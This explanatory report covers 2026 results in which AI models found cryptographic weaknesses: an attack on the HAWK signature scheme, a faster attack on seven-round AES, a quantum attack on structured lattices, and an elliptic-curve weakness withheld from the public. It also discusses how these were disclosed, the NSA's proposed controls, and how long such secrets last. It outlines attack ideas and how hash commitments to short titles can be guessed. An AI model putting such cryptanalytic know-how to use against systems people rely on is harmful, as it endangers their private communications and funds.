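HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points. A few arrows are enough to describe a lattice, because adding and subtracting copies of them reaches every point. If the arrows are (5, 3) and (3, 2), two copies of the first minus three of the second gives (1, 0), which is much shorter. Anyone can find that by trial and error in two dimensions, but nobody knows a practical way to find the shortest arrows in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK uses a related problem, in which an attacker sees two lattices of the same shape and has to find the rotation that turns one into the other.

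NIST asked for additional post-quantum signature schemes in 2022, and one candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 at customer prices. A lattice has a symmetry if it looks the same after a transformation, as a square grid does after a quarter turn. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one until Mythos did.

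The expected work to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a practice target, fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break, but restoring their planned strength would have required doubling the size of their keys, which would have reduced the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

One Anthropic researcher supervised several copies of the model working together. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. One copy of the model dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second worked out how to exploit it. The two exchanged messages until both reported that the attack worked.

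### Seven rounds of AES

AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in 10 rounds. Cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left, and Mythos improved the best known attack of its type on the seven-round version. The attacker stores an enormous table of fingerprints computed from the middle of the cipher, then works inwards from the encrypted text and looks for a match. At one stage, the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with some other improvements it makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

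The attack still cannot be used in practice. The attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages a second. Real AES also has three more rounds than the version attacked.

In its first reports, the model wrote that AES was too well studied to yield anything. A researcher had to send several short messages telling it to keep looking for something worth publishing. It produced the central idea a few days later.

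Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running Anthropic's code to see whether it recovers a key, but the AES attack can't be run. Two Anthropic researchers therefore spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct, learning much of the cryptography as they went. Anthropic also consulted academics. A company in this position has a practical reason to tell outside experts early, because it may not know whether an attack is correct until they have checked it.

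### What HAWK's designers and NIST were told

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before publishing it. It also gave advance copies to partners in industry and the US government, but did not name the agencies, which may have included NIST. On 28 July, when the attack became public, news of it reached the mailing list where NIST and outside cryptographers discuss candidate schemes.

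The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day. No other fix was needed, because they controlled the scheme and no browser or phone depended on it.

The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work. The world is moving from RSA and elliptic curves to new methods, and is still choosing some of them, so a tool that finds flaws can help eliminate weak candidates before anyone builds them into products. But his optimism depended on some of the underlying problems turning out to be hard. Public-key cryptography relies on only a handful of these problems, and he thought too few people had studied them to rule out better attacks. The HAWK result supports that worry, because it required no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that experts already had.

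### What a theoretical attack means

The November results concerned methods that NIST had already chosen. ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a key, is in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage. ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the methods faster and more compact. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern.

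Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the work grows as the lattice gets extremely large. An attack can be much faster in this sense and still slower on every system in use. Suppose, with invented formulas, that the old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps on a lattice of size *n* and the new one *n*^(10 log *n*), where log *n* is the number of times you must double 1 to reach *n*.

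| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^640 steps |
| 2,048 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,210 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 steps | 2^1,440 steps |

At 256, the old attack is far better. The new attack overtakes it before the last row and its lead keeps growing, but by then neither attack can be carried out.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The stronger versions keep *n* at 256 but add more blocks of that size, and the computation required for the attack rises steeply with the number of blocks. The attack would also require a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

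### How outside cryptographers judged it

CIRG recommended continuing the migration to post-quantum methods, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old ones. It advised adopters to pick the highest security level they could support and to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. It expected somebody to improve the attack soon but could not say whether the improvements would ever matter for real systems. Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, told people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change was more likely to expose their data than the attack was.

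Opinions differed more about the longer term. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) called the attack "a total nothing result", pointing out that a practical quantum attack on RSA has existed on paper for 32 years without doing any harm. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas, thought it was a huge development. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he recalls asking in 2022 why NIST was taking a risk on structured lattices when it could have accepted larger keys, and warns that researchers often reduce such impractical resource requirements. Anthropic took a position between these views. It said the attack had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report reproduced in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026).

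Anthropic found no better way to attack either standard with an ordinary computer, and its three other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, the slower alternative that Aaronson preferred. CIRG treated the failure to find a better attack as meaningful evidence. It urged AI companies to report what they had tried, what had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent, because cryptographers can learn little from an unsuccessful search unless they know how thorough it was.

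### Two weeks of private briefings

Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). Recht says Anthropic employees gave a presentation at MIT the same day. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT professor who later spoke for the review group, hosted the meeting, which was closed to the public, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency network, said Anthropic then postponed publication twice, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026).

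The secret began to come out after about ten days. On 26 November Aaronson wrote on his blog that AI companies were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography. That weekend Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the review group's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and a statement marked "Forthcoming". Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that Weis had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not a hint. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, found it ironic that people took a group formed to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe.

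Meanwhile Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had learned the title of the main paper and posted its hash. Aaronson first described Hoskinson as one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, but called him only "a cryptocurrency executive" in the wording that Tsai copied a few days later. Hoskinson may therefore have heard the title from someone other than Anthropic.

### Why the hash hid nothing

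Hoskinson's hash, like those in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, was meant to prove prior knowledge without revealing it. This relies on nobody being able to run a hash function backwards.

Someone who can guess the input doesn't need to reverse the hash. They can hash each guess and compare the result with the original, and a match confirms that the guess is exactly right. Mathematicians build titles from a fairly small stock of technical terms. If a title has five parts and each has 20 plausible wordings, there are 3.2 million candidates, which a laptop can hash in seconds. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable, to generate plausible titles until one matched.

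Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it, and revealing the string later. With 128 random bits, a guesser would have to try 2^128 strings for every possible title. The hashes in Anthropic's ledger need the same protection if the original text is short and predictable.

A hash also proves very little. Hoskinson's showed only knowledge of a title, not of an attack. Google gave stronger evidence in March 2026 for its estimate of what a quantum attack on cryptocurrencies would require. It published a zero-knowledge proof, which let outsiders check the claim without seeing the details of the attack (sysdesign-wiki, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, 2026). The identity scheme that the US Army tried to suppress in 1987 works on the same principle.

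Any specialist could tell from the title, which began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms", that the new attack scaled far better than the known ones, but the title left out the reassuring part of the result. After reading it on the morning of 30 November, Aaronson wrote that some of the main post-quantum methods were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he assured readers that current encryption was in no imminent danger. Anthropic released the papers late that day. Aaronson then added what he considered the most important new fact, that the cost also grows exponentially as the number of blocks increases.

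### Whether the private stage was worth it

In 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a paper that claimed an efficient quantum attack on lattice cryptography. Experts examined it in public for more than a week before they found a mistake, according to AQtive Guard's *a close call lattice cryptography safe for now*. Everyone had equal access to the paper, but until then nobody could say whether the new lattice-based standards were sound.

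Anthropic's papers came with computer-checked proofs, so the reviewers did not need to spend their two weeks looking for errors in them. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes, however, that such a check does not establish that an attack is practical. The reviewers assessed practicality themselves, using AI models to improve the attack and estimate the resources it would require. They concluded that it threatened nobody, and their conclusion was published on the same day as the papers, so the first people to read about the attack could also read that assessment. NIST (2026) published a statement on the recent research three days later.

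Anthropic's delay in releasing the papers caused several days of alarm. Recht argues that the company could have posted them immediately without any harm. Aaronson could not see why it did not release them as soon as the rumours started. Knodel argues that waiting was responsible and that the commentators should have been more patient.

Three researchers who had seen the draft paper told NPR that the attack was no threat, but asked not to be named because the paper was still private. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack would need 2^1,000 quantum bits, whereas the review group's figure is for operations. The attack is impossible either way, but readers could not check the figure against the paper or ask a named expert about it.

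Access was uneven too. The review group's members came from universities and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, but when the group launched, it did not explain on its website how it chose what to review or whether it had any formal authority. The US government had the drafts for two weeks, and there is no sign that any other government did. Some people in the cryptocurrency business apparently knew at least the outline, when rumours about encryption could move prices.

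A short private review was reasonable because an accurate estimate of the cost was worth waiting for. The case for continuing it was much weaker by 27 November, because people feared something worse than the papers contained. However, early publication might not have ended the rumours, since Anthropic and OpenAI also had undisclosed findings about encryption already in use.

### Why Anthropic could publish these attacks

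When these papers came out, nobody could have used them to decrypt a message or forge a signature that anyone relied on. HAWK had no users, the AES attack stopped three rounds short of the full cipher, and the lattice attack needed more computation than any conceivable machine could perform. But designers could use the results immediately. HAWK's team dropped a weak scheme, and anyone adopting ML-KEM could pair it with a method that does not depend on structured lattices.

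The lattice papers carry some risk. Anyone can now try to improve the attack, including governments that would keep their improvements secret. If one of them succeeds and also builds a large quantum computer, it could read ML-KEM traffic that it recorded years earlier. But rivals might have found the same idea anyway. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, an essay on Schneier's website about Chen's attempt, had already predicted that quantum cryptanalysis of lattice-based cryptosystems would be a fruitful subject, with more attacks to come. Publication at least gives the standards' defenders the same starting point as attackers.

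In July, Anthropic wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness with an immediate effect on real systems, and that academia, government and industry would all need to help decide. By early December, Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption that people were using, and it did not publish the methods.

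## The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026

On December 2, 2026, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the US government announced that AI companies had told it about weaknesses in encryption already in use. Over the next week, officials and executives confirmed a few more facts, and unnamed sources gave reporters others. By December 8, those sources had identified elliptic-curve cryptography as the affected method. No official or company had confirmed this or said what an attack would cost.

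### What officials and the companies confirmed

The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) said in a joint statement that American "SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. SI means "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order that President Trump signed in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

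After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA issued separate advice that day to people who run or supply classified and military systems, describing a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a short statement supporting a faster migration.

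Britain confirmed the discovery on December 3. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that it was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. Martin's account does not make clear whether British cryptographers had checked the attack themselves or were relying on the NSA.

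On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. But they declined to publish exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported.

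### What unnamed sources added

Almost everything the public has heard about the months before December comes from anonymous sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. The administration then asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

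On December 7 the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic had known about a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography since at least October, and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarised the report. The two accounts are consistent if the companies first warned officials about what their models might soon do and later reported an actual weakness.

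It is harder to tell how far the companies had got. VandeHei wrote that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They may have had an attack on paper and not spent the money to carry it out, or they may have had no complete attack and expected their models to find one with a longer search. Whitehouse's talk of a valid discovery fits an attack on paper better, but VandeHei may have been describing what the companies believed some months earlier.

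| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies tell the NSA and CAISI about their models' fast progress | Unnamed sources |
| October or earlier | Anthropic knows of the weakness | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | OpenAI finds or replicates the weakness, and Google's cryptography research almost stops | Unnamed sources |
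| November 30 | The news site The Information reports a pause at OpenAI | News report |
| December 2 | US agencies announce the discoveries, and Cloudflare's chief executive says his company received a briefing | Official statements and a named executive |
| December 3 | Britain confirms the discovery, and NIST publishes a statement | A named official and an official statement |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the findings are theirs | Company statement |
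| December 6 | Axios and Reuters report on the NSA's requests to the companies | Unnamed sources |
| December 7 | The *New York Times* identifies elliptic-curve cryptography | Unnamed sources |

If the October date is right, Anthropic knew of the weakness for more than a month before the public heard that anything was wrong.

### "Separately found" or "replicated"

The companies wrote that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses. In Tangermann's summary of the *Times* report, OpenAI "replicated" what Anthropic had known. These claims differ because people who replicate a result already know that it exists and may also know how it works.

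If OpenAI's researchers had heard even a rumour that somebody had weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, they would have known where to look and that it was worth continuing after many failures. Mythos had no such hint when it worked on AES, and it needed repeated urging to continue.

"Separately" is a weaker claim than "independently", since two teams can work apart after hearing the same rumour. VandeHei and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) both used "independently", but the companies did not. The companies' statement also leaves open whether they found the same weakness or two different ones.

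The secret may not last long if two laboratories found the same weakness within a month or two of each other and neither had a hint, because others with similar models could soon find it too. One of Reuters' sources, in a story carried by Geo News, mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Ninety days after the end of October is late January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, and most other organisations will take much longer. This calculation is rough because a Chinese laboratory would also have to look in the right place and be as lucky.

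If OpenAI had a hint, its success is weaker evidence that a laboratory without one would find the weakness quickly. But that success would show how much a hint can help, and everyone has had several hints since December 2.

### Who received a briefing

The NSA and CAISI heard from the companies directly, while the NCSC heard from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA. The December 5 statement mentions reports only to the US government. It is unclear whether Washington briefed any ally besides Britain.

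Among the companies that run the internet, Cloudflare is the clearest case of one that was briefed. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, who revealed the company's briefing on December 2, called the matter "a big deal" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Cloudflare signed the eight-company statement, but a signature does not prove that Amazon or Oracle, for example, received the same briefing. Some outside cryptographers apparently knew as well. Soghoian thought they were keeping quiet partly because anyone who talked might be told nothing more about the most important event of their careers.

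It is unclear how much NIST's cryptographers knew, although NIST sets the American civilian standards and had approved P-256. On December 3 NIST said it had assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. As Soghoian points out, the statement seems to refer to the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures. NIST also urged organisations to migrate faster and said it would soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the older methods. It posted the statement late in the afternoon, without a link from its home page or news pages.

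CAISI may have passed on what it heard in the summer, but nobody has said so publicly. The public therefore got its most useful technical information from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because of episodes such as Dual_EC.

### The White House Accord

When the two companies issued their statement on December 5, the White House published one by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who said that AI companies must act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". Trump and six AI companies had signed the accord in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) says it creates no legally binding rules. At its launch,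 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

Such promises concern how a company supervises its own models. They would not by themselves require it to report a codebreaking result to the NSA, or give the NSA the right to decide who else may learn of it. Clayton was appealing to the companies' goodwill, which they seem to have shown already.

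### How the NSA's advice gave clues

The NSA did not name the weak method, but it had to tell operators what to look for. Its guidance asked them to record the algorithms in each system and to check especially for any outside its approved lists. It gave these examples:

- DSA, an old signature method;
- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521;
- EdDSA, a signature method that usually uses a 256-bit curve;
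- outdated versions of Diffie and Hellman's key agreement;
- pairing-based cryptography, a specialised use of elliptic curves.

Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, looked for a common feature among the listed algorithms. He set aside DSA and the outdated key agreement because they had almost disappeared from the web. The others mostly rely on curves of about 256 bits. The list excluded P-384 and P-521, larger curves of the same kind, and did not mention RSA. An attack that made 256-bit curves too weak but left larger ones strong enough for now would explain the whole pattern.

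Valsorda found more support elsewhere in the advice. Operators who could not yet use post-quantum signatures could fall back on P-384 or on RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The NSA also accepted a hybrid key agreement that combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve, so an attacker has to break both. It had previously recommended against hybrids, but browsers already supported this one, so people could switch to it quickly. The agency also did not mention any advance in building quantum computers. Valsorda concluded that the new attack probably runs on ordinary computers.

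Using P-384 as a stopgap also fits the rumour Cook analysed, that a curve of *N* bits gives only *N*/3 bits of security. P-384 would then give 128 bits, the security people had expected from P-256.

In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less convinced by the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. He explained the urgency more simply, saying that AI is getting better at mathematics and officials know how slowly government systems change. In 2008, for example, the White House told agencies to adopt DNSSEC, which lets computers check that they have the right internet address for a website, by December 2009. Nearly 17 years later, some federal sites still do not use it.

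Hurst's objection greatly weakens the argument from the list. A clue is useful only if it would be surprising without the thing it is supposed to reveal, and the NSA would probably have written much the same list anyway. The change on hybrids is better evidence because it departed from earlier advice, but an agency that simply wanted people to migrate faster might have made the same concession.

Later reports favoured Valsorda's conclusion. On December 3, Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken", which to cryptographers means weaker than expected, though he did not know the details. The *Times* report on elliptic curves came four days later. These accounts may not be entirely independent, since many cryptographers had read Valsorda's post by December 3, and a source could have been repeating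 its conclusion with more confidence. But the *Times* also had details, such as the dates at each company, that nobody could have worked out from the NSA's list. The weakness is therefore very probably in elliptic-curve cryptography, though it is a little less certain that it affects P-256 in particular.

The NSA could have hidden more by warning about everything at once. Prince came close to this when he told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. A broad warning reveals less to attackers but also gives defenders less help deciding what to replace first.

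### How serious the weakness is

Outsiders do not know how much work the attack takes, or whether anybody has used it to recover a real key. Tangermann, summarising the *Times*, writes that the weakness affects only a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. That could mean P-256, which is weaker than P-384 but protects a large part of the internet. It could also mean a smaller or less common curve, which would affect far fewer people. The *Times* sources apparently also said that an attacker would not need a quantum computer.

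The official phrase "immediate and widespread" does not rule out a serious attack that few have the resources to carry out. Valsorda suggested that the threat might be immediate for a handful of targets and become widespread only as the attack improved. This would be consistent with Whitehouse's view that only states could use the attack.

The danger also depends on how much traffic an attacker could read for the money. Browsers and websites usually create new elliptic-curve keys for every connection, so an attacker would have to repeat the attack for each recorded connection. If recovering a key cost $10 million, to take an invented figure, reading 100 connections would cost $1 billion unless the attacker could reuse much of the work, and few conversations are worth that much.

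Signatures are a more attractive target because some signing keys stay in use for years. An attacker who recovered the key of an organisation that vouches for websites could forge certificates for any number of sites. Bitcoin also relies on 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures. If recovering a key costs $10 million, a thief would profit only from wallets worth more than that, and some are.

The NSA may already have known about the attack. Soghoian notes that the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and that outsiders know very little about its codebreaking successes since the Second World War. If the agency did know, it would mainly have learned from the companies' reports that others could now find the weakness too. That would be a reason to protect American systems quickly, but so would learning about the weakness for the first time, so the speed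 of the warning doesn't show whether the agency already knew.

### What partial disclosure cost

The government and the companies wanted people to migrate quickly without panicking, and their messages differed in how urgent they sounded. On the same day, the NSA wrote of a significant threat, the joint statement said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and Prince told people not to underestimate it. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advice and called the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

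Reporters had to guess at the missing details. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went well beyond what the NSA had announced. The same day, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. By December 5, an unnamed American official felt the need to tell Caputo and colleagues that "people don't need to hoard food".

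The timing made things worse. On Monday, November 30, readers learned that Anthropic had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, and on Wednesday, December 2, the NSA told them to switch to it immediately. Even Schneier was surprised at first, because cryptographers have studied post-quantum methods for less time than the older ones. Anyone unaware that there were two separate discoveries could reasonably have concluded that neither kind of encryption was safe. The NSA did not explain the difference that day, so Whitehouse had to do it on December 3.

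Caputo and colleagues reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. If the weakness does affect Bitcoin's curve, part of the fall would have happened eventually, however the news got out. But investors had to guess how serious the problem was, and people who had known since October could have traded before everyone else, though no public evidence shows that anyone did.

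Many organisations brought their migration plans forward. Anthropic and OpenAI set a target of 2027, having previously expected to take several more years, and Google and Mozilla also sped up. According to Matishak and Martin, an order that Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect key agreement on their most important systems, until 2031 to replace signatures on those systems, and until 2035 to finish everything else. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

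Soghoian worries that the result will resemble repairing the Year 2000 date bug, but without the years of planning and testing. Partial information makes this more likely. A hospital that knew that only P-256 was weak could temporarily move its signatures to P-384 or RSA, if its equipment allowed, and take time to test the post-quantum replacements. Without official confirmation, its technicians have to act on blog posts or try to replace everything at once.

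The warning brought some benefits even without the details. Hurst notes that equipment buyers can now cite it when they insist on devices whose encryption they can update later. All the suppliers also heard the same message on the same day. Much of the repair had already happened. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and install automatic updates would get the rest without doing anything. The connections already protected may still rely on older signatures, however.

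### Paused research and the NSA's proposed rules

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less sure that all three had. The NSA told the *Times* that it was not "slowing down advances in technology". It said it was working with the laboratories to defend against the threat while advancing research that improves national security.

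Soghoian describes the pause as a shutdown that the NSA imposed, but Reuters reports that the agency asked for it and the companies agreed. The difference matters because the government has no clear legal power to order such a pause, though companies may find a request hard to refuse. VandeHei reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

The pause also had drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work, and both sources described frustration among researchers. The leading American laboratories had nearly stopped studying the older encryption methods while many people wanted to know how weak they were. News of the pause also let outsiders guess that somebody had found something. The Information reported on November 30, two days before the government confirmed the discovery, that OpenAI had told its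 researchers to avoid this kind of mathematics. Schneier expected the pause to help for only a few months, until models that anyone can download become as capable.

According to the same two sources, the NSA has shown the companies a set of possible rules that would go further.

The NSA would see any significant finding from AI-assisted codebreaking before anyone else outside the company. Reuters did not report how the NSA would define "significant". If the company decided which findings were significant, it might overlook an attack whose importance only a specialist would recognise, but the NSA would need to see much more of the research to decide for itself.

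People in the AI industry would need US government clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The government often requires clearance for private employees who work on its secret projects, but has rarely used it to restrict theoretical science. AI companies employ experts from around the world, and would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results once the government classified them.

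Companies would make it harder for commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with their models. By December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had already started doing this for attacks on widely used cryptography.

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. They would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the export rules of the 1990s. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on December 6 that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The companies' joint statement was less supportive, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

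## How long secrets last and how they get out

By withholding their attack, Anthropic and OpenAI give everyone else time to migrate before another group finds it or somebody reveals it. The table shows how long earlier secrets lasted, as a rough guide to how long this one might. It counts from the first date on record, so some secrets may have lasted longer than it shows.

| Finding | First to know | Told next | Until someone else found it | Until the public knew | How it got out |
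|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to read Enigma | Poland, late 1932 | France and Britain, 1939 | No known case | About 35 years in Polish, 41 in English | Soviet spy, later books |
| Reused Soviet pads (Venona) | US Army, 1943 | FBI and British intelligence | No known case | About 50 years | Soviet spies, later official release |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, 1970–74 | NSA | 2 to 6½ years | The same (GCHQ's part: up to 28 years) | Rediscovery |
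| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | NSA | About 15 years | About 15 years | Rediscovery |
| Flaw in SHA | NSA, by April 1994 | NIST | About 3 years | About 4 years | Rediscovery, after the repair gave a clue |
| Possible back door in Dual_EC | NSA, by 2004 | NIST, in part | Months | About 3 years (documents: 9) | Outside analysis, then Snowden's leak |
| Windows flaw behind EternalBlue | NSA, by 2012 | Microsoft, 2017 | No known case | 5 years or more | Theft |
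| AI-designed toxins | Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, by 2021 | Weapons specialists | No known case | Under 2 years | Deliberate release |
| Gap in DNA screening | Microsoft, autumn 2023 | Two DNA suppliers | No known case | Just over a year | Deliberate release |
| Attack on HAWK | Anthropic, by June 2026 | HAWK's designers | No known case | 1 to 2 months | Deliberate release |
| Quantum attack on lattices | Anthropic, by November 2026 | Cryptographers and the US government | No known case | 2 weeks after the briefings | Guessed title, then release |
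| Weakness withheld in December | Anthropic, by October 2026 | US government | 2 months or less, perhaps with a hint | About 2 months (method still secret) | Official warning, inference, press leaks |

Outsiders worked out all four of the older mathematical secrets, from public-key cryptography to Dual_EC, before any insider talked. This took between a few months and about 15 years. The time seems to have depended more on how many outsiders were looking than on how well the holders kept quiet. Few academics studied ciphers in 1974, but by 2005 companies such as Certicom employed specialists in the mathematics behind Dual_EC.

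The Enigma and Venona secrets lasted longer because outsiders could not repeat the work without thousands of intercepted messages. People who knew those secrets leaked them to Moscow decades before the public learned of them. The secrets from 2021 onwards seem short-lived mainly because their finders chose to publish, so they are a poor guide to how long such findings would otherwise have stayed hidden.

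### What two studies of software flaws measured

Nobody has a large sample of mathematical secrets, but two groups of researchers measured rediscovery for software flaws in 2017. RAND, an American think tank, studied 207 exploits (working attacks on software flaws) that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* treats the private group as a stand-in for a government agency. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years.

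Ablon also checked at the end of each year what share of the group's flaws somebody else had found and made public. The median was 5.7%, which is lower than the average life of 6.9 years would suggest, because the yearly count includes flaws the group had found only weeks before and because a few years with unusually high figures hardly affect a median. A constant 5.7% chance per year would give an average life of about 17 years.

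In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted how many were reported independently more than once. Their first version, in July, put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, according to Naked Security. In October they lowered it to 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. They had found that many duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

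If the chance of rediscovery is *r* each year, the chance that a secret survives *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, so small differences in *r* matter over time.

| Yearly rate | Found within 5 years | Found within 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | 56% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 49% | 85% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, first version) | 56% | 90% |

Over the 14 years of RAND's data, the actual figure was 40%, not 56%. Rediscovery slows down because people find the easy flaws first. Herr and colleagues saw the same slowdown over a shorter period, with more than 60% of Chrome and Android rediscoveries coming within a month of the first report. If half of all flaws have a 20% chance of rediscovery each year and the other half have a 1% chance, about three quarters of the flaws still secret after five years will be the ones that are hard to find. A secret that has already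 lasted is therefore likely to last longer than an average one, unless somebody invents a better way of searching.

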